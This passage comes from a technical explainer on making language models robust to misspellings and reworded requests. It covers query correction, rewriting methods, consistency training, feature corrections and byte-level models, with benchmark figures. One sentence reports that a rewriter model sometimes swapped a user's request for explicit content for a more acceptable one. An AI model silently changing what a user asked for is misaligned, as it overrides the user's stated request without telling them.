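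Some assistants already correct messages before using them to search for documents. Typos harm this search more than they harm the language model. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for physicists working on the ATLAS experiment at CERN. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, corrects the spelling of each question and fills in what words such as "it" refer to before the system searches with it. The developers keep a more aggressive form of rewriting switched off by default. They also tried searching with a made-up passage that answers the question, which found more of the relevant documents but often introduced false details.

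Few measurements of the delay have been published, but correction can be very fast. The corrector in *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (2026) takes less than 4 milliseconds. It attempts to correct only 72% of misspelled queries, compared with 99% for a general language model, because its developers consider over-correction worse than a missed error. It still makes fewer character errors overall (11.6% against 27.2%). However, the corrector handles only search queries, which are just a few words long.

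A general language model is slower because it has to rewrite the whole message before the assistant can start. At 100 tokens per second, a 50-token question takes half a second, which most users would accept. A pasted contract of 5,000 tokens takes 50 seconds, and the model could over-correct each name, number and quotation in it.

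## Rewriting requests, and training for the same answer to different wordings

Correcting errors doesn't help with a reworded question. A tenant who asks "Is it legal to withhold rent while the heating is broken?" has made no mistake, but the assistant might give a better answer to a different wording. Engineers can have a model restate the request before answering it, or train the model to give the same answer to different wordings. Both approaches rely on the wordings having the same meaning.

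### When two wordings are the same request

In practice, two wordings can be treated as the same request if every good answer to one would also be a good answer to the other. "Can I stop paying rent?" and "Am I allowed to stop paying rent?" meet this condition. "How do I stop paying rent?" is worded just as similarly, but a tenant who asks it wants a procedure. A tenant who asks "Should I stop paying rent?" wants advice, which they may need even if the law is clear.

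Language models write most of the paraphrases in robustness tests, and many are faulty. For *Say It Another Way* (2025), Chataigner, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 reword short scenes from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Each prompt allowed only one kind of change, such as replacing prepositions. Human annotators then judged 4,452 of the paraphrases and rejected any that broke the instruction, sounded unnatural or changed the meaning. The last two columns of the table show what percentage of all paraphrases of each kind were rejected for changing the meaning.

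| Kind of rewording | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek | Meaning changed, GPT-4o | Meaning changed, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More formal style | 92 | 89 | 2 | 4 |
| Other prepositions | 82 | 65 | 2 | 2 |
| Synonyms | 77 | 62 | 9 | 20 |
| Active to passive or back | 33 | 39 | 21 | 11 |

Most rejected paraphrases kept the meaning and failed for another reason, so the validity rate understates how many paraphrases kept the meaning. But changes of meaning are easy to miss. For example, one model turned "a candidate for a software company" into "a candidate from a software company". People also disagree about such cases. Cohen's kappa for synonyms was only about 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator accepted "avoided a lot of work" as a paraphrase of "missed a lot of work", and another rejected it.

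A model can look less robust than it is if some paraphrases in a test change the meaning of the question. Suppose that a tenth of the paraphrases do this. A model answers 90% of the original questions correctly, but its answers to the changed questions match the old answer key only 40% of the time. Its score on the paraphrases falls by 0.1 × 50 = 5 points, even if it does as well on the real paraphrases as on the originals. That is about as large as the drop for paraphrases in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, though this doesn't show that changes of meaning caused that drop. Some apparent fragility is therefore probably a fault in the test, but it can't all be, because Romanou and colleagues still found losses after checking that nearly all their altered questions kept the crucial information.

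Automatic filters only partly solve the problem. Chataigner and colleagues built one from measures of similarity, fluency and grammar. Annotators had judged only 43% of the accepted paraphrases that switched between active and passive voice to be valid. On filtered paraphrases of this kind, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B in abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% of its original value. The drop may reflect real sensitivity to wording, but MMLU has only 100 abstract algebra questions, and the effect on this model across all eight subjects tested was not significant (p = 0.09).

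### Restating the request before answering it

Rewrite-then-answer became known through *Rephrase and Respond* (2023). The method works as follows:

1. A model receives the user's message with an instruction to restate it more clearly, keep all its information and not answer it yet.
2. The model writes the restatement.
3. A second call gives the restatement to the answering model, preferably together with the original message.
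4. The answering model replies to the user.

The same model can rewrite the request and answer it. A single prompt can ask the model to rephrase and expand the question and then respond. This avoids an extra call, though the reply takes longer to generate.

For the tenant, the restatement might be "My heater is broken and my flat is usually cold. Does the law let me withhold rent until my landlord repairs it?" This is clearer, but the tenant never said that payments would resume after the repair. Giving the answering model both versions lets it detect such additions. A restatement also tends to turn dialect into the standard variety, even if nobody asked for that.

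Unlike self-denoising, which only repairs errors, restating a request may change every word. The new wording may be easier or harder for the model, so restating should help on average only if it systematically makes requests easier, for instance by stating outright what the original implied.

Another option is to answer several rewordings and take a majority vote, which requires no guess about which wording is best. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly in 70% of its possible wordings. If the errors are independent, a vote over three wordings is right with probability

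0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If only 40% of the wordings lead to the right answer, the same formula gives 0.352, so voting lowers accuracy. Voting strengthens whatever answer most wordings lead to, so it suits questions that a model usually gets right but occasionally misses because of the wording. Such questions were common in Hu and colleagues' tests.

### Rewriting real users' messages

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, tested rewriting on messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. They took 4,927 English conversations from the public collection WildChat. The conversations covered common tasks such as programming, writing and mathematics, and in each one the user seemed dissatisfied at some point. They had a model rewrite the message before the disappointing answer, using the conversation so far as context, and had a model answer the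 new version. GPT-4o then compared the new ending with the original.

| Rewriter | Answering model | New ending better | Original ending better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6% | 19.1% |
| Ministral-3B | GPT-4o | 66.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Ministral-3B | Ministral-3B | 42.6% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 36.5% | 63.1% |

The 80% win rate greatly overstates what rewriting achieves. The new answers came from GPT-4o, a different model than the one that gave the original answers, and the researchers had selected conversations in which the original answer disappointed someone. They did not test how GPT-4o would do on the original messages. It might well have won most comparisons without any rewriting.

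The first three rows use the same answering model, so they can be used to compare rewriters. The win rate was 21 points higher with GPT-4o as the rewriter than with Llama-3-8B, so the quality of the rewrite matters. This doesn't show that any of the rewrites beat leaving the message alone.

Rewriting worked better in long conversations, where the rewriter had more context and less to guess. For GPT-4o-mini, the win rate rose from 68% in conversations of fewer than five turns to 81% in longer ones.

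A rewriter often has to guess what the user wants. In a sample of 100 rewrites, annotators found possible assumptions about the user's intent in 74, such as that the user had Excel 2016. They rated the assumptions "very" plausible in 65% of those 74 rewrites and less plausible in the remaining 26 or so. They judged that 74% of the rewrites kept the user's intent well, 21% kept it somewhat and 5% kept it less than that. In software questions, rewrites that lost the intent tended to add specific details or goals, while those that only tidied the structure or shortened the text usually kept it.

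Sarkar and colleagues recommend that, early in a conversation, a model ask a question rather than guess. This is good advice for vague messages. "Ruleta Casino", one of the prompts in their data, has no clear meaning for a paraphrase to preserve, so any useful rewrite has to invent a request. An improvement in such cases comes from filling in missing information, so it is weak evidence of robustness to wording.

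The rewriter also made some errors that a spelling corrector would not. When a message began with "modify:", it sometimes carried out the modification instead of restating the request. When a message asked for explicit content, the rewriter sometimes replaced the request with a more acceptable one.

The evaluation has weaknesses. The human annotators were the researchers themselves. They scored 23% of a sample of comparisons as ties, while GPT-4o scored none that way. GPT-4o used the most extreme scores 82% of the time, compared with 12% for the researchers. On the comparisons that weren't ties, GPT-4o and the researchers agreed moderately well about which ending was better.

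### Rewriting only when the answers disagree

Rewriting every message puts clear requests at risk. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, use the stability of a model's answers to decide which questions to rewrite:

1. The model answers the question twice, with some randomness. If the answers agree, that is the final answer.
2. If they disagree, the model answers twice more. If the two new answers agree, a majority vote over all four decides.
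3. If the second pair also disagrees, the model rewrites the question and answers the new version once. That answer is final.

The vote in the second step always picks the answer from the second pair. That answer has at least two votes, and since the first two answers differ, no other answer can have more than one.

The next table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-8B answered correctly with each of three strategies, for each of the resulting groups of questions. The questions come from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and OlympiadBench, a harder set.

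| Questions and strategy | First pair agrees | Second pair agrees | Both pairs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, single answer | 94.2 | 65.2 | 33.3 |
| MATH-500, majority vote | 96.1 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| MATH-500, rewrite | 93.4 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| OlympiadBench, single answer | 63.4 | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| OlympiadBench, majority vote | 65.4 | 44.8 | 4.1 |
| OlympiadBench, rewrite | 61.1 | 38.1 | 27.8 |

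Rewriting a question can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong, and the change in the score is the difference between the two rates. On the least stable OlympiadBench questions, rewriting raised the score from 4.1% to 27.8%. Only 4.1% of answers were right before, so rewriting must have corrected between 23.7% and 27.8% of all answers. On the stable questions, it lowered the score by 2.3 percentage points on OlympiadBench and 0.8 on MATH-500. Rewriting only the unstable questions avoids this loss.

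However, the exact rates are uncertain because the group scores don't fit the overall results. Weighted by group size, they imply that single answers on MATH-500 are right about 77% of the time, but the reported figure is 84.4%. The comparison on unstable questions is also biased towards rewriting. Two answers that disagree can't both be right, so questions selected for disagreement have unusually bad sets of original answers. A fresh answer to the unchanged question would probably also have beaten 33.3%.

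The rewriting prompt asked the model to remove unnecessary description and shorten the question. This explains a typical failure, in which the rewrite kept the question but dropped all the numbers. The original problem gave the numbers of people who joined a football club, a table tennis club or at least one of the two, and asked how likely a football player was to play table tennis too. Successful rewrites often spelled out a condition that the original had left implicit. In one geometry problem, the rewrite also added the requirement that certain points lie strictly inside the sides of a figure. The model then got the right answer, but the rewrite had narrowed the question.

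Across seven sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 61.3% with single answers, 68.9% with a vote over six answers and 75.8% with this method. Much of the gain may be due to the 8,000-token context limit used in these tests. Doubling the limit to 16,000 raised single-answer accuracy on OlympiadBench from 46.4% to 60.7%, close to the method's 61.9% at the lower limit. The model had probably often reached the lower limit before finishing, and a shorter question with its key conditions spelled out would help it finish within the limit.

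With 16,000 tokens, the method still averaged 83.8%, against 79.6% for the vote. Most of this advantage came from three sets with only 30 or 40 problems each. The advantage on the four larger sets was just over one point.

Lin and colleagues also compared their method with SCoP, which rewrites every question once, answers it five times and takes a vote. On programming tasks, SCoP did slightly worse than a single answer for all three models tested, while Lin and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's average from 74.2% to 75.6%.

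Such methods are harder to use in an assistant. A program can check whether two numbers are equal, but two good replies to the tenant will differ in wording, so checking whether they agree may require another model call. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. On OlympiadBench, 37% of the answers in the stable group were wrong, and the method accepts them without further checks.

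The methods differ greatly in how often they run a model for each message.

| Method | Model calls per message |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 |
| Restate and answer in one prompt | 1, with a longer reply |
| Rewrite-then-answer with two prompts | 2 |
| Answer *k* separately written rewordings and vote | 2*k* |
| SCoP, as tested by Lin and colleagues | 6 |
| Rewrite only after disagreement | 2, 4 or 6 |

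On MATH-500, 66.4% of questions took two calls, 10.0% took four and 23.6% took six, an average of 3.1. The average is higher for harder questions. A developer who now uses one call would pay for about three times as many calls, and some users would wait for several calls in a row.

### Training for the same answer

Training can avoid these extra calls. The simplest approach is to tune a model on several wordings of each request, all paired with the same reply. Liu and colleagues' models gained little from similar training. Consistency training also compares how the model handles the different wordings.

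*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) compares the model's internal states. Let h be the state after one request, h⁺ the state after a paraphrase of it, and s a measure of similarity. A typical contrastive loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(h, h_k)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the paraphrase and some examples that call for other replies, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls when the state for the paraphrase moves closer to h and the others move away. The second part is essential, because a model could otherwise satisfy the first by treating all requests alike. Engineers add this loss to the usual one for producing the right reply.

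*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (2024) works on the replies instead. It first tunes a model on similar versions of each instruction. The tuned model then rates its own replies and is trained further to favor those it rated higher. This method needs no human ratings, but if the model confidently rates a wrong reply higher, the training can reinforce it.

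In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez search for difficult cases in the model's internal representations, without relying on written paraphrases. They observed that the wordings a model handles worst tend to be represented far from the original wording. Their method therefore alternates between finding a change to the internal representation that makes the model perform badly and training the model to perform well despite that change. This can cover wordings that nobody thought to write. However, the change may not correspond to any sentence, so annotators can't check whether it preserves the meaning.

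### Consistent but no more accurate

Consistency training can make a model's answers more consistent without making them any better. Suppose a model answers four multiple-choice questions, each in three wordings, before and after training.

| Question | Right answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, A, A | A, A, A |
| 2 | C | C, C, B | C, C, C |
| 3 | B | B, D, D | D, D, D |
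| 4 | D | A, A, A | A, A, A |

Before training, the model gave the same answer to every wording of two of the four questions. After training, it did so for all four, but it still got six of twelve answers right. Training made it give its most common answer to every wording of a question, which corrected one wrong answer on question 2 and changed one right answer to a wrong one on question 3.

If the first wording is the clean one, the gap also closes completely, because the clean score falls from 75% to 50% while the score on the other two wordings rises from 37.5% to 50%. *RoParQ* (2025), a benchmark and training method for paraphrased questions, measures robustness by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across wordings. In this example, training changes the accuracies for the three wordings from 75%, 50% and 25% to 50% each, so the standard deviation falls from about 20 points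 to zero.

Consistency has some value of its own. Two tenants with the same problem should get the same advice, and a developer can more easily find an error that occurs every time. But when an error is consistent, the user can't get the right answer by rewording the question.

### Correcting an average shift

Retraining a large model is expensive, so Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, instead add a small correction to a finished model. They tested it on changes of format and small alterations to the text, including typos. They did not test paraphrases, but their analysis shows what any correction of this kind can and can't do.

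Let M(x) be the score a model gives to an answer after reading x, and let δ be a random alteration. The average shift is

E[M(x + δ)] − M(x)

If this is zero, alterations raise the score as much as they lower it. If it isn't, they shift the model towards certain answers, and subtracting an estimate of that shift should help. This is called debiasing, though it is unrelated to social bias.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero and "no" when it is below. Two messages score −1 and +3, and the model answers both correctly. Typos raise both scores by 1.5 on average, to +0.5 and +4.5, so the first answer becomes wrong. Subtracting 1.5 restores both original scores.

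Now suppose the clean scores are −1 and +1, and typos move them to +0.5 and −0.5. Both answers are now wrong, and adding a constant can't fix both, because the first score has to go down and the second up. Debiasing with a constant therefore fails when alterations push the scores of different messages in opposite directions. It is also unnecessary, and possibly harmful, when alterations improve the answers. Zhou and colleagues observed all these cases.

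A constant also can't remove random variation around the average. One of their bounds on how far an altered input can move the score is

ε = C + √(V × m / φ)

where C is the largest average shift, V bounds the variance, m is the number of inputs, and φ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Subtracting a constant can reduce C but leaves V unchanged.

Their more flexible version lets the correction depend on the message. It uses a linear formula to predict the shift from the model's internal features. They fit the formula to pairs of clean and altered inputs, which doesn't require correct answers. The method adds almost no computation to a reply, but a developer needs access to the model's weights to use it.

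They tested it on classification tasks with three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main results include only tasks on which the model scored at least 70% on clean inputs and lost more than 1% when the inputs were altered. The figures below are averages over tasks. Losses and changes are percentages of the model's original clean score, and "recovered" is the share of the loss that the correction removed.

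| Model and alteration | Loss | Recovered | Change on clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, format | 17.9 | 93 | −2.9 |
| Olmo, format | 16.7 | 68 | −3.7 |
| Llama, format | 26.2 | 20 | −4.9 |
| Qwen, text | 2.8 | 55 | −1.1 |
| Olmo, text | 26.9 | 51 | −12.8 |
| Llama, text | 21.3 | 66 | −16.4 |

For Qwen with format changes, the correction regains about 17% of the clean score on altered inputs and loses 3% on clean ones, so it improves the overall score if more than about 15% of inputs are altered. For Llama with text alterations, it regains about 14% and loses 16%, so it helps overall only if more than half of inputs are altered.

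Some outright failures don't show in the averages. On one task, format changes lowered Olmo's accuracy by 13.4 points. The flexible correction lowered it by another 1.3 points on altered inputs and by 9.6 on clean ones. On the same task, the simpler version with constants found no useful value for four of the six combinations of model and alteration. Llama's average recovery for format changes was 20%, with a standard deviation of 97 points between tasks. A penalty term can limit the loss of accuracy on clean inputs, but an engineer has to tune it.

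A small test on generated text suggests that the layer at which features are corrected also matters. Text alterations lowered Qwen's score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by 34.3 points. Correcting its features at layer 8 recovered 69% of the loss, while correcting them at layer 32 increased the loss by 80%. These results are preliminary, and long replies like an assistant's remain untested.

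### A comparison on format, not meaning

Researchers usually test each new method on their own tasks, so it is hard to tell which works best. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on the same 52 tasks: worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning with LoRA, a way of choosing output that accounts for the model's sensitivity, and template ensembling, which combines the answers from several prompt formats. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, straightforward fine-tuning did not consistently improve robustness, even with varied prompts in the training data. This agrees with the weak results of tuning on garbled or reworded instructions.

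The study also covers batch calibration, which uses a group of prompts to estimate how strongly a model is biased towards each answer, then subtracts that bias. This can make classification more robust to format changes. Debiasing builds a similar correction into the model. In this form, both methods need a fixed set of answers, so they can work for a developer sorting messages into categories but not for a general assistant.

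This comparison changes only the layout of a prompt, for example by replacing the colon after "Answer" with a dash. The words stay the same, so the right answer certainly does too, which makes the test cleaner than most tests with paraphrases. But a method that does well on it may not help with rewording. Developers can use one format for all their prompts, but they have no control over how the tenant asks about the heater.

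## Models that read bytes instead of tokens

With noise-augmented training, a model learns to handle oddly split words, and a corrector fixes misspellings before the tokenizer runs. A byte-level model has no tokenizer and reads text as raw bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store it. UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, digit or space and two to four bytes for most other characters.

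### One wrong key, one changed byte

In bytes, the tenant's *heater* is 104 101 97 116 101 114, and the misspelled *heayer* is 104 101 97 121 101 114. Only the fourth byte differs, whereas the toy tokenizer used four tokens for the misspelled word instead of one. Swapping two letters, as in *landlrod*, changes two bytes. Leaving out a letter removes one byte and moves the later ones forward without changing them.

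Bytes correspond less closely to keystrokes in other scripts. A Korean syllable block takes three bytes, but no byte stands for a single letter, so one wrong letter changes the code for the whole block.

Even in English, a small change in the input doesn't guarantee a small change in the answer. The model still has to learn that *heayer* probably means *heater*. In TokSuite, the byte-level model handled English noise barely better than the average model.

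### Why bytes are slow, and how patches help

*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 4.4 bytes per token for the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, so a 1,000-byte message is about 230 tokens long. An ordinary language model runs all its layers once for every position in the text, so reading the same message as bytes takes more than four times the computation. Attention, which compares each position with earlier ones, has about 19 times as many pairs to compare (4.4²). This extra computation is one reason byte-level models have remained rare. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) states that all leading language models still used tokens at the end of 2025.

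Most recent byte-level models reduce computation by grouping neighbouring bytes into patches. A small network reads every byte, a large one runs once per patch, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. With patches of about 4.4 bytes, the large network takes as many steps as it would with tokens. Unlike tokens, patches don't come from a fixed list, so any string of bytes can form one, and the small networks can still use individual letters.

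Designers have tried several places to cut. Cutting every four bytes is simple but splits the same word differently depending on where it falls. Cutting at spaces keeps words whole but doesn't suit every language, and nobody can adjust the length of the patches. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta researchers published in December 2024, cuts where the text becomes hard to predict:

1. A byte-level model with only 100 million parameters reads the text and estimates how uncertain each next byte is.
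2. A new patch starts wherever the uncertainty is high, or has risen sharply.
3. A light encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one vector.
4. The large model runs once per patch.
5. A light decoder writes the output, one byte at a time.

The uncertainty is the entropy of the small model's prediction,

H = −Σ_v p(v) log₂ p(v)

where v runs over the 256 possible bytes. H is 0 if the small model is certain and 8 if it considers every byte equally likely. Suppose that a patch starts wherever H exceeds 1.5. With made-up values, the tenant's word might look like this.

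| | 1st byte | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heater | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | h, eater |
| heayer | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 | h, eay, e, r |

After *hea*, the small model predicts *ter*. After the *y*, its predictions about what comes next become uncertain, so two more patches start. A typo can therefore break up patches much as it breaks up tokens.

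The effect of a wrong letter also spreads through groups of bytes. The encoder represents each group of three to eight bytes with a vector, which it adds to the vector of the group's last byte. Pagnoni and colleagues found these additions vital for matching token-based models. A wrong letter in the middle of a text belongs to 33 of these groups (3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8), so the large model's input changes more than the single wrong byte suggests.

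### Noisy text and the Byte Latent Transformer

Pagnoni and colleagues trained a byte-level and a token-based model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same text and with the same amount of computing. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the byte-level model averaged 61.1 and the token-based one 60.0. On MMLU, the byte-level model scored 57.4 and the token-based one 58.1. Reading bytes therefore did not clearly reduce accuracy on ordinary text. However, the researchers lowered the threshold for starting a new patch before testing, which improved the byte-level model's scores but added steps. They matched the models' computing by counting arithmetic operations, and they note that existing software runs token-based models more efficiently.

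They then applied five kinds of damage to HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses which of four endings best continues a short passage. The damage affected the passage, the endings or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The closure column compares the two models trained on the same text, and the last column shows Meta's Llama 3.1, a token-based model of the same size trained on 16 times as much text.

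| Damage | Tokens | Bytes | Closure | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | | 80.7 |
| Capitals with a space after each letter | 45.6 | 57.9 | 32% | 61.3 |
| 10% of characters dropped | 53.8 | 58.2 | 11% | 57.3 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 37% | 65.0 |
| 20% of characters repeated, up to four times | 57.0 | 66.6 | 37% | 61.5 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 47% | 76.5 |
| Average of the five | 56.9 | 65.1 | 30% | 64.3 |

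Pagnoni and colleagues report an average of 64.3 for the byte-level model, but its five scores average 65.1. The higher figure is consistent with the 8-point advantage they claim in their text.

The byte-level model has a real advantage, but it is smallest for the damage that most resembles mistyping. With dropped characters, it scored 4.4 points higher than the token-based model, and its gap was only 11% smaller (22.4 points instead of 25.3). Some dropped characters also remove information that no model can recover. The advantage is larger when there is a space after every letter, but few people type whole messages that way.

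Llama 3.1 nearly matched the byte-level model's average, so more training text can apparently improve robustness about as much as byte input does. The comparison is imperfect because Llama 3.1's training text was different as well as longer. But an assistant's developer usually chooses among finished models already trained on vast amounts of text, and these results give no evidence that byte input would still add 8 points to one of those.

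### Converting a finished model

Training a byte-level model from scratch to match the best token-based ones would be extremely expensive. Byteification avoids most of that cost by converting an existing model. Pagnoni and colleagues put the main layers of Llama 3.1 into their own byte-level design and trained it on another 220 billion tokens. The MMLU score fell only from 66.3 to 63.7, but the score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 83.4 to 66.6.

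Minixhofer and colleagues designed Bolmo specifically for converting existing token-based models to read bytes. They started from two Allen Institute for AI models, Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion, and kept the main layers. They first trained the new parts to reproduce the original model's behaviour, then trained the whole model on bytes. They report training on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of what training from scratch usually takes.

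A tokenizer uses the text that follows to decide where a token ends. It ends a token after the *r* in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". A model that places boundaries using only the letters so far cannot reproduce this. Bolmo therefore looks one byte ahead while reading a prompt. While writing, it predicts each byte together with whether a patch ends there.

On science and mathematics tasks, Bolmo's larger version scored 16.5 points higher than a byte-level model of similar size trained from scratch, and it stayed competitive with its token-based original. The loss of accuracy on clean text is easier to see in the smaller version. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) report that its published scores on seven tests average 60.4, compared with 61.9 for OLMo 2. On MMLU, it scored 37.2 and OLMo 2 scored 40.4.

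Bao and colleagues' own method works in smaller steps:

1. An encoder reads bytes and learns to produce, at the end of each token, the same vector the original model would have looked up for that token.
2. The whole model learns to match the original's next-token probabilities.
3. A separate part learns where the tokenizer would have ended each token.
4. New parts replace the token output, and the model learns to write bytes.

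After the third step, the model reads bytes but still writes tokens. The four steps together use 125 billion bytes of web text. For Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the MMLU score fell from 73.0 to 68.5, and the average score over eight tests fell by 2.2 points.

The loss appears to be much larger on a test that requires the model to write at length, which those eight don't. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the original Qwen scored 84.2 and the fully converted version scored 53.5. These scores come from separate experiments, so the settings may differ somewhat. A version that read bytes and wrote tokens, and was given the tokenizer's own boundaries, scored 79.6, so most of the loss probably comes from writing bytes.

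Bao and colleagues tested the converted models on HellaSwag with the same five kinds of damage.

| Model | Clean | Average of five kinds of damage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, tokens | 73.6 | 58.2 | 15.4 |
| Bytes in, tokens out | 72.5 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| Bytes in and out | 69.7 | 48.9 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tokens | 73.8 | 54.1 | 19.7 |
| Bytes in, tokens out | 72.9 | 53.3 | 19.6 |
| Bytes in and out | 71.2 | 50.6 | 20.6 |

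Conversion made neither model more robust on average. On dropped characters, the versions that write tokens did better than the originals by 2.1 points for Qwen and 0.3 for Llama, but the fully byte-level versions did worse by 6.5 and 3.3 points.

This is probably because the converted models learned to imitate a tokenizer on ordinary text. Bao and colleagues found that their converted model almost always ends a patch just before a space. When every letter has a space after it, the model ends a patch after every letter, and when a space is missing, it can't find the end of the word. The Byte Latent Transformer's advantage on noisy text may therefore depend on having been trained on bytes throughout.

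They tried to reduce cuts at spaces by penalising them. The gap between Llama's accuracy on clean and damaged text fell by 26%, from 19.6 to 14.5 points, and they describe the result as effectively "noise-invariant". But the penalty lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 58.5 on clean text and from 53.3 to 44.1 on damaged text. Training on text without spaces, by contrast, raised accuracy on text with dropped characters from 52.3 to 54.0 and left the average unchanged.

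### Noise training compared with byte input

Bao and colleagues also compared byte input directly with noise-augmented training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and two converted versions of it for ten passes each on damaged HellaSwag questions. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Tokens | Bytes in, tokens out | Bytes in and out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.8 → 71.9 | 72.9 → 73.6 | 71.4 → 70.9 |
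| Spaced capitals | 46.6 → 46.6 | 48.8 → 56.1 | 32.3 → 55.6 |
| Dropped characters | 52.0 → 59.3 | 52.3 → 58.3 | 49.2 → 51.7 |
| Random capitals | 53.8 → 57.6 | 51.8 → 56.4 | 48.1 → 60.7 |
| Repeated characters | 49.1 → 58.6 | 48.7 → 56.4 | 44.4 → 50.6 |
| All capitals | 69.1 → 64.1 | 64.8 → 67.7 | 63.4 → 64.7 |
| Average of the five | 54.1 → 57.2 | 53.3 → 59.0 | 47.5 → 56.7 |
| Gap | 19.7 → 14.7 | 19.6 → 14.6 | 23.9 → 14.2 |

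The model in the middle column, which reads bytes but still writes tokens, finished with the highest average, and Bao and colleagues conclude from this that the byte-level design adapts better. Its 1.7-point lead comes entirely from the test with spaced capitals, where the token-based model learned nothing in ten passes. Without that test, the averages after training are 59.9 for tokens, 59.7 for bytes in and tokens out, and 56.9 for bytes in and out.

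Noise training improved accuracy on dropped and repeated characters, the kinds of damage most like typing errors, far more than byte input did. It raised the token-based model's accuracy by 7.3 points on dropped characters and 9.5 points on repeated ones. Switching to byte input without noise training changed accuracy by +0.3 and −0.3 points. When all three models had the same noise training, the token-based model scored highest on both, though its one-point lead on dropped characters may be due to chance.

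The model in the right-hand column is another example of how closure can mislead. Its gap closed by 40%, compared with 25% for each of the others, because it had the most accuracy to regain. It still finished with the lowest accuracy on clean text and the lowest average on damaged text.

After noise training, the byte-reading model in the middle column scored 73.6 on undamaged text, while the token-based model fell to 71.9. The token-based model also lost five points on text in capitals, which some people type. Adding byte input to noise training might therefore reduce the harm it does elsewhere.

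This comparison covers only one task, and it uses the same kinds of damage in training and testing, which favours noise training. The fully byte-level version was also unfinished. Bao and colleagues had trained its new output parts to write bytes, but not yet the whole model. Before any noise training, the finished version scored 50.6 on damaged text, compared with 47.5 for the unfinished one.

### A 27-billion-parameter model without patches

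Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted a much larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, without using patches. Its tokenizer already had a token for each of the 256 bytes, so they deleted nearly all the others, reducing the vocabulary from 248,320 tokens to 384. They left the main layers as they were and continued training on bytes, about half of them from Wikipedia and the rest mostly from dictionary entries and conversations that the original model had written. This took about 1,430 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips. The table gives scores for the original and converted models.

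| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 97.0 → 93.0 | 96.4 → 96.0 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 94.0 → 95.4 | 92.8 → 93.6 |
| HumanEval+, programming | 90.2 → 88.4 | 92.7 → 90.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, exams in English | 80.1 → 78.8 | 79.4 → 78.1 |
| C-Eval, exams in Chinese | 89.9 → 85.4 | 88.1 → 83.4 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 87.8 → 88.2 | 81.9 → 76.2 |

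Most scores changed little, but the model lost 4 to 6 points on Chinese exams, school mathematics with reasoning, and instruction following without reasoning. These are single runs, so they don't show how much the scores vary by chance between runs.

Speed suffers much more, because each step takes as long as before but produces only one byte. On the same hardware, output fell from 33.1 to 7.7 characters per second in Chinese and from 115 to 24 in English, so a reply takes four to five times as long to write. With a pasted document of about 65,000 bytes, the reply starts after 30 seconds instead of 4.5, partly because the software is less well tuned for byte input. An extra component that predicts several bytes ahead could recover much of the writing speed, but it didn't fit on the single graphics card used for this comparison.

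The conversion also damaged abilities that its training text, which was only in Chinese and English, didn't cover. In a small test with 22 languages, the original model could translate into and answer questions in at least 21, whereas the converted one managed 11 without reasoning and 13 with it. Asked in Hindi for the capital of India, the converted model answered "Hindi". It could still copy a sentence exactly in every language, so it could read and write the bytes even where it could no longer use the language. By one measure, it also repeated itself in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% for a commercial model given the same questions.

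Zhang and colleagues show that a large model can still work after it is converted to read plain bytes. They report no test on misspelled requests, so they don't show that users who make typos would get better answers from the converted model.

### Spelling a word and understanding it misspelled

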